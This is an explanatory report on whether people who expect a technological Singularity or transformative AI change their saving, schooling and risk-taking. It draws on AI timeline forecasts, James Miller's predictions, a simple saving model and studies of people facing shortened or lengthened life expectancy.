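# Do people who expect a Singularity change their plans?

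## What it means to expect a Singularity

The Singularity, or technological Singularity, is a hypothetical point at which technological change transforms human life beyond what anyone can now predict. In most accounts, the main cause is machine intelligence. Computers match and then surpass human thinking, and the pace of invention no longer depends on human brains. Some people expect this within their own lifetimes. In this report, a "believer" is anyone who gives that outcome a substantial probability, and the word doesn't imply that they hold the view on faith or that they are wrong.

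Expecting a Singularity should affect ordinary decisions. A pension may pay out forty years from now, medical training takes about a decade, and a child born in 2026 will turn 18 in 2044. Anyone who seriously expects machines to transform the world before then has a reason to reconsider saving for the pension, starting the training or having the child. Whether believers do reconsider, and whether that would be sensible given that they may be wrong, depends first on exactly what they expect.

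### Three meanings of the word

An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety (research and advocacy meant to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe), lists meanings of "Singularity" that range from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Its classification comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who distinguished three schools of thought and attributed to each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

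The accelerating change school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the next few decades will bring more change than the last few did. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and a careful forecaster can predict roughly when a given technology will arrive. A person who thinks this way can still plan, because they expect markets and property to persist and changes to come sooner.

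The original meaning of "Singularity" is the event horizon, from the writer Vernor Vinge, who coined the term. Humans have been the cleverest minds on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and a world with cleverer ones would differ in kind. The strong claim is that nobody can foresee that world at all, just as you can't know where a chess computer will move unless you play as well as it does. If so, present plans are useful only until the Singularity, but this view offers no alternatives to them.

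Yudkowsky counted himself and the statistician I. J. Good in the third school, the intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier. He compared the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each step triggers an average of 0.9 further steps, the process stops after about ten in all. At 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone contains more than a hundred steps, and growth continues until it meets a physical limit. On this view, the design of the first such system may settle everything that follows, so a believer has a reason to work on that design rather than on building personal savings. Fox (2011), in *Planning for the End of the Era*, traced the same divergence for people deciding whether to save.

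Forethought's later *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, while expanding chip production requires building new factories. An explosion driven by software alone could therefore leave people much less time to react than one that needed all three loops.

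Yudkowsky complained that people mix the schools together. The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's trends past smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099, for example, contradicts both of the other schools. A believer can make the same mistake with money by picking shares on the assumption that trends will continue smoothly, while also believing that money will soon mean nothing.

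Forecasters often prefer a plainer term, "transformative AI", for AI that changes the economy at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI could meet this definition without improving itself or making the future impossible to predict.

### Four scenarios

Someone who knew when advanced AI would arrive would still not know how to prepare for it, because the best preparation depends on what happens afterward. Four scenarios cover most of what believers and their critics have in mind.

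In the ordinary scenario, work, prices and retirement continue much as now, perhaps because AI stalls or turns out to be one more useful technology. In the extinction scenario, advanced AI kills everyone, and savings are useless. In the abundance scenario, AI makes everyone so rich that private savings hardly matter. In the lost-wages scenario, people have more reason to save, because AI does most paid work and they live on what they own or what others give them.

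Two people who expect the Singularity on the same date may therefore behave in opposite ways. One may run down a pension while the other doubles it, and both may be acting on what they believe. Knowing only that someone "expects the Singularity" is not enough to predict which they will do. Some expectations also don't fit any of the four categories well, such as a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses power to machines. A saver who expects that future would need to know who would still honour property claims.

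### How common the expectation is

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of Swedish adults. Of a random sample of 4,046 people, 1,026 (25.4%) responded between June and October 2024. Respondents were asked whether AI development will or will not lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control". About a third (33.9%) answered that it will, and then chose a period in which they expected this to happen. Of all respondents, 9.5% expected such machines within ten years, 13.7% in eleven to twenty years, and 10.8% later.

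The survey does not show that a third of Swedes expect a Singularity. Respondents could answer only "will" or "will not", so someone who puts the chance at 30% would probably choose "will not", despite having good reason to think about their pension. Someone who chose "will" may not expect it until the next century. The question also had no option for people who expect a superintelligence that stays under control.

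Some of the answers also seem inconsistent. Only 28.4% expected computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, fewer than expected machines beyond human control. Both could be true, since a superintelligence might be unable to do some physical jobs, but guesswork seems at least as likely an explanation, and Fors Connolly and colleagues concede that it is unclear how informed the answers are. They also found that people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence tended to have other worries. In one group, 42% of the sample, about two thirds expected it, and about 70% expected mass unemployment and a serious decline of democracy. Many of these people may have been expressing a general unease about AI more than making a forecast.

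The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports the latest round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents had all published at leading AI venues. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. About a quarter put it at 25% or more. The response rate was only 10%, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

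### How far forecasters disagree

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a given level. The blogger thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the level matters as much as the date, because people who argue about timelines are often talking about different milestones.

Two groups publish regular forecasts, which differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier prediction tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), using a strict definition: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human. The AI Futures Project, a small group, bases its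 forecasts on explicit models. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens that year.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) shows how such a model produces a date. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2 at the time, that it would be 20 when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, and that the excess over 1 would double every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the model reaches that point in spring 2028. Anthropic employees' estimates of their speed-up implied a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would move the date to late 2027.

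| Who, and when asked | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| The same researchers | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI as defined above | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
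| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 (AI Futures Project) | A company would give up its human programmers before its AI | 60% by January 2030 |

Some of the spread comes from wording alone. The first two rows are 56 years apart even though they come from the same survey, and its organisers could not fully explain the gap. Some also comes from the conditions that forecasts assume. The AI Futures Project forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company holding it back.

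Since then, the shorter forecasts have become even shorter. In early November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported that progress at the AI company Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive during 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task would exist before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

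Commentators dispute how much the METR report shows. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the evidence covers only the automation of AI research. METR did not test whether an AI that excels at AI research soon excels at everything else, which is the point that people with long timelines dispute. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in messy real work than the influential forecasts project.

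Cautious forecasters also have a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. The institute's panel, for example, was asked in spring how long a software task AI would manage with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Its three groups gave medians of 3 to 3.5 hours, but METR measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. This record is a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about the leap from faster research to superintelligence, because nobody has a track record of predicting that.

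For someone making plans, the range within one forecast can matter as much as the disagreement between groups. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the institute's median expert gives a 25% chance that it will arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A person who is 35 in 2026 would be 48 at the first date and 74 at the second, so the second half of their career would fall between the two.

### What changes in a believer's map

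People who take such forecasts seriously revise their cognitive map, or working picture of which futures are plausible, which goals still seem worth pursuing and which risks matter most. A 30-year-old accountant, for example, might ordinarily expect to retire at 67 and give little thought to a world without accountants. She considers seniority and a paid-off house worth years of effort, and she worries most about illness, redundancy and a fall in the market. If she comes to believe that transformative AI has an even chance of arriving by 2040, a world without paid accountancy becomes something to plan for. A qualification whose benefits take fifteen years to arrive becomes somewhat less appealing, and she may now worry more about the conduct of AI companies than about the stock market.

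People who come to expect a Singularity still give some probability, though less, to the futures they expected before. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it relies on the crucial events coming after 2027, and also bad if it fails when they come later. A change in expectations may also leave behavior unchanged. The accountant might keep her job and her pension because they serve her tolerably well in the ordinary and lost-wages scenarios, and because nothing she could do would help her in the other two.

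### Why the evidence is hard to read

Stated belief is a weak guide to whether someone expects a Singularity. A survey answer about superintelligence has no consequences for the person giving it, and in some circles people may predict that it will come soon partly to fit in. Researchers therefore look for revealed belief, which they infer from what people do or pay. Behavior can also have several explanations. A young man without a pension may expect extinction, or he may be short of cash or bad at paperwork. A believer who saves diligently may be a hypocrite, or may just be prudent in case the Singularity doesn't happen.

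The cases that reach the public are also unrepresentative. Reporters look for striking believers, and some reporters start out incredulous. *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, in Scientific American, opens with the interviewer's astonishment that smart people believe things he finds preposterous. Yudkowsky had already added a mocking fourth meaning of "Singularity" to his three, "Apocalyptism", for readers who pick up the idea third-hand and conclude that it is a religion for geeks. A believer who changed nothing, or only moved some money between funds, gives reporters little to write about. The most quoted people also come from what Mother Jones calls a small world, in which two of the leading forecasters are married to each other, so ten anecdotes from that group may carry little more information than two or three.

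People may also adopt a belief because it suits what they already wanted to do. Someone who never liked saving can use the extinction scenario as a respectable reason not to, and someone who already wanted to work on AI can use the intelligence explosion as a reason why the work is urgent. An observer who meets them later can easily conclude that the belief shaped their choices. It would help to know whether their conduct changed after the belief did, and whether it changed more among people whose timelines moved further. Even that is difficult to establish when forecasts shift within a few months. By April, when the AI Futures Project published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A degree or a mortgage that someone began two years earlier reflects what they believed then.

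## What economic reasoning says a believer should change

Economists explain much of saving as consumption smoothing, in which people save in good times and borrow in lean ones to keep their living standards steady. Training for a career and avoiding danger are similar, because people give something up now for a benefit later. Economists can therefore work out how these choices should change when people's expectations about the future change. James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts, tried this in an October 2008 talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Jose.

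### Miller's predictions

Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, summarised Miller's talk, which Wood attended. Miller asked what people would do if they came to believe that the world could be close to paradise in 20 or 30 years, with much longer lives. He expected them to take more care to stay alive, avoid dangerous activities and sign up for cryonics, the preservation of dead bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope of later revival. He also expected them to stop locking money into long-term investments, which would presumably include pensions, and to avoid long courses of study that technology might soon make irrelevant, such as learning a foreign language.

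The prediction about safety is easy to check with rough numbers. Suppose an activity carries a one-in-10,000 risk of death. For someone who expects another 40 years of life, it shortens her life by about a day and a half on average. If she also sees a 10% chance of a Singularity that would let her live another 1,000 years, the average loss rises to about five days. If she instead expects extinction in 25 years, the loss falls to less than a day, and she has slightly less reason to be careful than her neighbours do. Miller later held both expectations. In the podcast episode *James Miller*, Khan reports that Miller put the chance of human immortality at 10% and the chance that AI would push humans aside at 90%, with humans becoming obsolete around 2050. On those odds the average loss is still about four and a half days, because most of the expected years come from the small chance of living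 1,000 more. The calculation counts every year of life equally, though, and that chance would add little reason for caution for someone who doesn't want to live for centuries.

Miller, who joined the cryonics organisation Alcor in 2008, made his case for cryonics in its magazine, Cryonics (2012). He had once doubted that anyone could revive a frozen body, but he changed his mind when he considered how fast AI might speed up science. If computing power per dollar doubled every year after the first human-level AI, a single machine would match a million scientists within twenty years. A shorter wait also makes storage less risky. A cryonics organisation with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 72% chance of lasting from 2012 to 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, but only about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years. Miller conceded that the Singularity was a "variance booster" that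 might destroy everything people care about, in which case cryonics would not help.

Not everyone who hopes for revival becomes cautious. The same issue of the magazine profiles Todd Huffman, an Alcor member who had helped set up medical communications in Afghanistan, and remarks that some cryonicists shudder at the risk of taking a flight. Huffman answered that the science he hoped for needed a stable world, and that somebody had to work on the causes of instability.

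Miller's example of a foreign language is less convincing, even on his own dates. Someone who started learning a language in 2008 and took two years would have had 18 years to use it before 2028, the earliest date he suggested. Translation software has since taken over part of that use without any Singularity, so when a skill loses its value may have little to do with when a Singularity happens. His argument is stronger for long training. A student who began ten years of medical training in 2026 would practice for only four years if machines replaced doctors in 2040.

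A few hundred believers at a conference could not move interest rates, but if enough people saved less, rates should rise because borrowers would compete for a smaller pool of savings. People who expected to be rich later would also want to borrow more now. But businesses might want to borrow less. *James D. Miller on Singularity Rising* (Danaylov, 2013) lists the scenarios in Miller's 2012 book. In one, companies rethink their investments because they expect intense creative destruction, in which new products replace old ones. A firm that expects its new factory to be obsolete within ten years may not build it or take out the loan. Interest rates therefore depend on businesses' expectations as well as savers'.

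These were all predictions about what people would do if they came to believe. Within days, the news site Singularity Hub presented them as fact in its summary of the Summit. The summary, quoted in The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008*, said that believers in a near Singularity "radically change their behavior in terms of risk tolerance, eating habits, and investment horizon", and warned of dangerous upheavals if large numbers came to believe. It offered no evidence that anyone had changed their behavior. The Daily Grail's blogger worried instead that the Singularity had a "rapture-like" effect on some people and clouded their thinking.

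### Objections at the Summit

Whether it is sensible to act as Miller predicted depends on how likely his paradise is. The science journalist John Horgan told the same audience that its hopes were too high. He thought progress had been flat in fields including nuclear fusion, cancer, gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness, and he said that advocates of the Singularity used rhetoric better suited to religion than to science. According to Wood, Kurzweil agreed that not every technology improves exponentially, but replied that medicine was becoming an information science and would speed up as computing had. This disagreement matters for saving because a retired person needs food, heating, housing and medical care, and cheap computing makes her savings unnecessary only if it makes those things cheap too.

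Wages caused a sharper dispute. Marshall Brain, the founder of HowStuffWorks, predicted that robots would take over the work of waitresses, drivers, construction workers and teachers, and urged governments to prepare. *Libertopian Doublethink on the Singularity* (Hughes 2008) collected the scornful responses. One reviewer of the event, Kevin Dick, said that economic history contradicted the idea that machines would leave fewer jobs for humans. Another, Patri Friedman, said that some of Brain's claims were refuted by comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. For example, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary should still employ him, because an hour of her time is worth more in court. Hughes, a sociologist, replied that nobody trades with ants, and that if machines were as far above people as people are above ants,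 it was hard to see what people could offer them.

Friedman's principle is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. The secretary keeps his job because the lawyer has only so many hours in a day. If anyone can buy another machine that types for 50 cents an hour, no employer will pay a human typist much more than that. Miller's book allows for this outcome. In one of the scenarios Danaylov lists, competition from billions of cheap AIs drives wages almost to zero and makes investors rich. That is the lost-wages scenario, so a reader who found it the most likely should save more, contrary to the prediction in Miller's talk.

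The New Atlantis reports that the investor Peter Thiel told the 2009 Summit that the most dangerous possibility might be a Singularity that takes too long to arrive. Several decades earlier, he said, people had expected Americans to become rich and bored, but real wages had not risen since 1973 and people were working longer hours. He added that all credit is a claim on the future. A worker who decided not to save because of the 1960s predictions would have reached old age without the predicted wealth and with nothing to live on.

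### A saver who may not need her savings

The following example is an illustration made up for this report, with deliberately simple numbers. A woman earns 100 over her working life and nothing afterwards. She saves an amount *s*, earns no interest on it, and lives on it in a retirement as long as her career. She has logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her satisfaction: going from 10 to 20 is worth as much to her as going from 50 to 100. With probability *q* her savings turn out to be useful. Otherwise extinction or abundance makes them irrelevant. She chooses *s* to maximise

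ln(100 − *s*) + *q* ln(*s*)

Saving one more unit lowers her satisfaction now by 1/(100 − *s*) and raises it later by *q*/*s* on average. Her best choice makes these equal, which gives *s* = 100*q*/(1 + *q*). If she is certain she will need the money, she saves 50 and lives equally well in both periods. If she thinks there is an even chance she will need it, she saves 33, and at a 10% chance she saves 9.

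The choice between these amounts matters less than one might expect, at least for moderate beliefs. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her savings will be useful, but ignores this and saves 50 like everyone else. By her own reckoning, the mistake is about as bad as a 6% cut in her spending throughout her life. If she saves 33 and then does need the money, she also ends up about 6% worse off than if she had saved 50. She therefore has little to gain from adjusting her saving, and inertia or a dislike of paperwork could easily outweigh it. The stakes are much higher for someone who is 90% sure that savings will be useless. By her reckoning, ignoring the belief is as bad as losing about a third of her spending. But if she acts on it and turns out to need the money, she ends up about 43% worse off, because she has to live on 9 after spending 91 during her career.

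She may not be able to survive retirement on 9. If in retirement she needs at least 20 to get by and gets satisfaction only from what she spends above that, the best choice becomes *s* = (100*q* + 20)/(1 + *q*).

| Chance that savings are useful | Best saving with no minimum | Best saving if she needs at least 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 60 |
| 50% | 33 | 47 |
| 10% | 9 | 27 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 20 |

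With a minimum, her saving never falls below 20, however sure she is that the money will be useless. This is because the formula treats falling below the minimum as infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of it is not worth taking. That assumption is extreme, since most people who run out of money can fall back on relatives or the state. The less they can rely on either, the closer their case is to the right-hand column.

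Belief in a Singularity can also raise saving. Suppose now that she is sure to reach retirement and need money then, and that she will receive 50 in that period from a pension or part-time work. She needs to save only 25, which leaves her 75 to spend in each period. If she comes to believe there is an even chance of the lost-wages scenario, in which the later income vanishes, her best saving rises to about 42. Higher investment returns in that scenario would not change this amount. If her savings quadrupled, each unit saved would buy four times as much, but with logarithmic utility each extra unit of spending would be worth only a quarter as much to her, so the two effects cancel.

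The effects can also offset each other within one person. Suppose she gives a 50% chance to extinction or abundance, 25% to an ordinary retirement with her later income of 50, and 25% to a retirement without that income. She should save 25, the same amount as if she had never heard of the Singularity, so a researcher who looked at her savings would see no sign that she believed in it.

Miller's prediction of lower saving therefore applies to believers who mainly expect extinction or abundance. It fails for those who mainly fear losing their wages, and it may fail for those who expect a mix of these outcomes. The example also assumes that the woman knows her probabilities and decides only once. Real believers may not know their probabilities and may have to decide repeatedly, so they need rules that work with rough guesses. Three plausible rules are to plan for the futures in which the plan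 matters, to prefer reversible changes, and to weigh one's own forecast against those of informed people who disagree.

### Planning for the futures in which the plan matters

Suppose the woman has already saved 33 and has to choose between government bonds and shares in AI companies. If extinction or abundance makes money useless, her choice makes no difference, so she can ignore those futures and ask only which investment would serve her better in the ordinary and lost-wages scenarios. The rule works here, and it makes the decision much simpler because she no longer needs to know the probability of extinction.

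The rule gives the wrong answer when she decides how much to save. If she considered only the futures in which savings are useful, she would save 50 instead of 33. But the extra 17 comes out of her present spending, which she would enjoy in every future, including those that end in extinction. The rule is safe when all the benefits and drawbacks of a choice fall in the same futures. When a choice makes her worse off in every future but helps in only some, she has to take their probabilities into account.

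People who work on AI safety argue about a bolder version of the rule. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, responded to Yudkowsky, who had announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy for MIRI, the AI safety institute he co-founded. As Ladish understood it, Yudkowsky thought that humanity was very likely doomed, that people should maximise the log odds of survival, and that they should do so in a spirit of "dying with dignity". The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of extinction. On a logarithmic scale, doubling the odds counts equally from any starting point, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Ladish granted Yudkowsky's first two claims for the sake of argument but found the "dignity" framing depressing and demotivating.

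Ladish's alternative comes from card games. An "out" is a card that can still save a losing player, and a player who needs one should play as if it will come, because she loses in every other case. Similarly, someone who thinks humanity is probably doomed should work out how it might survive and act to make that more likely. This advice guards against giving up too early, which would reduce whatever chance remains. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* says that people who see no decent chance of success may abandon their research and then either lie in bed depressed or spend their salaries from big technology companies on short-term pleasures.

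The reply is that a player who thinks only about her outs can forget how unlikely they are, and how unsure she is that she needs one. Suppose she is 90% sure that only one card in twenty can save her. If she stakes everything on that card, she wins 5% of the time. Suppose steady play always loses if she is right about her position, but wins 60% of the time if she is wrong. Steady play then wins 6% of the time overall, so it is slightly better, even though she is 90% sure she needs that card.

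Believers are more likely than card players to make this mistake, because nobody has a complete list of the ways humanity might survive. One of those ways is that the danger is smaller than they think. A believer who empties her pension to fund a desperate rescue has bet everything on that rescue being needed, and she will want the pension if it isn't. Ladish's advice is therefore most useful for deciding what to work on, where a person can pursue an unlikely chance without giving up much else, but it is a poor guide to how much security to give up.

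### Preferring reversible changes

The woman in the example chose her savings once. Suppose instead that she starts with no other income and even odds that her savings will be useful, then learns for certain halfway through her career and can change her plan. Her best plan for the first half is still to save a third of her pay. If she then learns that she will need the money, she saves more and retires on 44 instead of 33. If she learns that she won't, she stops saving and spends what she has. Being able to revise the plan is worth as much to her as 15% more spending throughout her life, compared with about 6% for adjusting her saving to her belief at the start.

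This calculation overstates the value of flexibility, because real news about AI is rarely so clear and may come too late to use. It also assumes that she can withdraw her savings before she retires. If her pension fund holds the money until she is 67, she can't spend it when she learns that she won't need it. Miller's prediction makes most sense as advice against locking money away rather than against investing it. Someone who sold all their shares after leaving the Summit in October 2008 would have sold in the middle of a crash and missed most of the long rise that followed. If they had kept the shares in an account that they could draw on at any time, they would have benefited from the rise and could still have sold when the Singularity looked close.

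Keeping savings accessible often means giving up the tax relief, and sometimes the employer contributions, that come with a locked pension. If an employer matches what the woman pays in, her contribution is doubled, and it would make sense to turn that down only if she strongly expected to want the money before retirement. Accessible savings are especially useful, however, if work becomes unstable. Khan reports that Miller expects people to change careers about every five years as AI automates their jobs, and anyone who has to retrain that often needs money to live on while doing so.

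For some decisions, waiting is also hard to reverse. A 38-year-old who wants children can't put off the decision until forecasters agree, and a student who delays medical school for five years loses five years of practice if doctors are still in demand. A believer facing such a choice has to compare what she would lose in each case. If she trains as a doctor and machines replace doctors, she loses some years of study, but she may lose a career if she skips the training and doctors are still needed.

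### Weighing one's own forecast against other people's

A believer who has spent years thinking about AI may still be wrong about it, and informed people who disagree with her are evidence of that. The confident predictions specialists made at the 2008 Summit should also worry her. Wood reports that Dharmendra Modha, who ran IBM's cognitive computing laboratory, explained there why he expected the laboratory to be able to simulate an entire human brain at full speed by 2018. No laboratory did so. Miller's own record is mixed. He wrote in 2012 that cheap gene scanning would "soon" reveal the genetic basis of genius, and that people vastly smarter than any before them would follow shortly after. By the time of the podcast, he was satisfied with his predictions about computing but disappointed by the slow progress in human biology.

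How much other people's forecasts should change a believer's saving depends on what they forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave dates that imply roughly even odds of AGI by 2058, when someone who is 35 in 2026 turns 67. Suppose that half of the futures with AGI make savings irrelevant. In the simplest version of the example, with no minimum and no later income, someone who accepts the expert's odds should save 43. A believer who is 95% sure of AGI by 2058, and who agrees about what would follow, should save 34. If she split the difference with the experts, she would save about 39, so even a large disagreement about dates changes her saving only modestly.

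What happens after AGI matters far more. If the same believer thinks AGI would always make savings irrelevant, she should save only 5, and if she thinks it never would, she should save 50. Most published forecasts are about when AI will arrive, and people who are good at predicting benchmark scores or programming speed may not have good judgment about property rights, taxes or pensions in a world with few jobs. A believer has fewer informed people to consult on those questions, and less reason to be sure of her own answer.

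A believer can also defer too much to others. Superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, so a believer who adopted their dates would have repeated their mistake. Forecasters who all read the same reports and each other's estimates may also make the same errors. A believer has good reason to give her own forecast more weight if she has evidence the forecasters lack, for example from watching AI take over most of her engineering team's work, but not if she has only read the same public reports.

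## People who expected an early death or a dated end of the world

The saver in the last section followed a formula, but economists have measured what real people do when they learn that they will probably die young, or that they will live longer than they feared. Other researchers have studied people who feared nuclear war or expected the world to end on a particular day. None of these people were thinking about AI, but they had some of the same reasons to rethink saving and education as someone who expects a Singularity.

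### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that gradually destroys nerve cells in the brain. Symptoms usually begin in middle age, and no treatment stops them. Each child of a parent with the disease has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation, and a genetic test can show almost for certain whether they do. The disease cuts life expectancy to around 60, according to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who collected studies of early death for an essay on AI and interest rates.

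*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people who carried the mutation for Huntington's disease with people who had started with the same risk but did not carry it. The carriers completed less education and less job training. Everyone came from a family with the disease, so hardships such as caring for a sick parent should not explain the difference. Chow and colleagues report that carriers who found out early were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

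Oster and colleagues estimated the elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy at about 1.0, so a 10% shorter life expectancy goes with about 10% less attendance. Their earlier working paper gave 0.40 for finishing college. If an 18-year-old who expects to live to 80 comes to believe there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone when she is 37, her life expectancy falls by 11%, to about 71. Using the higher estimate, if students like her reacted as strongly as the people in the study, a school that usually sent 60 of them to college would send 53 or 54.

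People who expect a Singularity might react much less than carriers of Huntington's disease, because a probability in a forecast is easier to ignore than a test result. The disease may also have affected some carriers' education directly. Some people learn they are carriers because symptoms start early, and Huntington's impairs concentration and planning, so a student who drops out may already be ill.

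Most people at risk never take the test, although it is accurate and fairly cheap. NBER's *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012), a summary of a companion paper by the same three researchers, reports that untested people greatly underestimate their own risk. They also made decisions such as when to retire as if they did not have the disease. By the logic of the saving example, someone with an even chance of a fatal illness should instead behave somewhere between a carrier and a healthy person. A believer who gives extinction a 30% chance may likewise act as if the chance were zero, because the thought is unpleasant and nothing forces her to face it.

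### Longer lives in Malawi

AIDS had severely cut life expectancy in Malawi. In 2004 the government began to provide free antiretroviral drugs, which slow the disease and keep patients alive, and people came to expect longer lives. Baranov and Kohler (2017), in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, used the arrival of the drugs to test whether people who expect longer lives save more.

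In economic theory, expecting a longer life could raise or lower saving. People who expect to reach old age have a reason to save for it, but they may need to save less if they also expect more healthy working years. Some families had been saving for illness and funerals, and the drugs made that less necessary. Theory more clearly predicts that people will get more schooling, because a longer life gives them more years to benefit from it.

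Baranov and Kohler surveyed the same villagers in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Before 2007, the typical respondent lived 27 kilometres by road from a clinic with the drugs, and few people there had cars. By 2008, nearby clinics had begun to provide them, and the typical distance had dropped to about 9 kilometres. The researchers compared changes among people close to those clinics with changes among people farther away. Before the drugs arrived, the two groups were similar, and their circumstances were changing in similar ways.

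Living about 6 kilometres closer than average raised the chance that a person had any savings by 10 percentage points. Spending on children's education rose by about $2.50, a noticeable sum where reported earnings averaged $81 a year, and children completed an extra 0.3 years of school. Spending on clothes, seed and fertiliser did not rise. Seed and fertiliser pay off within about a season, so a farmer who expects to live another thirty years has little more reason to buy them than one who expects to live another five.

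Saving and school spending rose by similar amounts among people without HIV, who did not need the drugs, so better health can't explain the change. The researchers also asked respondents to divide ten beans between two plates to show how likely they thought they were to die within five years. In 2006 the average answer was 39%, although the true risk for people in their late thirties was about 10%. Living 6 kilometres closer to treatment added about six years to the life expectancy implied by people's answers. These villagers were far too pessimistic, but their plans still followed their beliefs, so a mistaken expectation about AI could change behavior in the same way.

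Baranov and Kohler could not rule out that some of the effect came from relief from the fear of AIDS, which may have improved people's mental health and made them more productive. They also counted only money, such as cash and bank deposits, because land and houses were too hard to value. Some of the new savings might have replaced wealth people had previously held in other forms.

In Malawi, each extra year of life expectancy raised the saving rate by an estimated 0.2 percentage points, which is a modest effect. Suppose a 35-year-old who expects to live to 85 comes to see a 30% chance of extinction when she is 50. Her life expectancy falls by about ten years, so at the Malawian rate she would save about two percentage points less of her income. Office workers with pensions probably wouldn't react exactly as subsistence farmers do, but a change of that size would be easy to miss in a believer's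 bank account because a rent increase could have the same effect.

A later experiment in Malawi changed beliefs directly. Researchers gave a randomly chosen half of about 1,500 people aged 45 or over information about recent mortality trends and their own chances of survival, according to *The Benefits of Knowledge* (AEA RCT Registry). The information was mostly good news, since people in such settings are often too pessimistic. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2020) found that a year later, those who had received it invested more in agriculture and took fewer sexual risks. The version published under the same title in 2024 (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues) reported an 8% rise in abstinence.

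The greater caution fits Miller's prediction that people who expect much longer lives will take fewer risks with them. The 2020 paper raises another explanation, which is that the villagers learned that people with HIV were living longer, so a new partner was more likely to be infected than they had thought. Farm investment also increased, whereas spending on seed and fertiliser did not rise in the earlier study. These findings may be consistent if farm spending is separated by how long it takes to pay off, since Chow and colleagues mention that livestock investment rose as well, and cattle repay their cost over years.

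The effects of information can also fade. Baranov and Kohler cite an earlier study by the economist Rebecca Thornton, who found that learning the result of an HIV test changed people's beliefs about their status only briefly. She found no effect on saving, as one would expect if the beliefs had faded. Similarly, an alarming essay about AI that changes how someone feels for only a month is unlikely to affect their pension ten years later.

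Only one of the Malawian studies involved people who became more pessimistic. *The impact of HIV testing on subjective mortality and investments in children* (Eriksson and Sovero, 2016) found that wives whose husbands learned they were HIV-negative came to expect a higher risk of death for themselves, and their households invested less in children. A woman's own negative result had no clear effect. One possible explanation for the wives' odd reaction is that they feared their husbands would now take more risks, and that worry could affect a household in ways unrelated to how long the wife expected to live.

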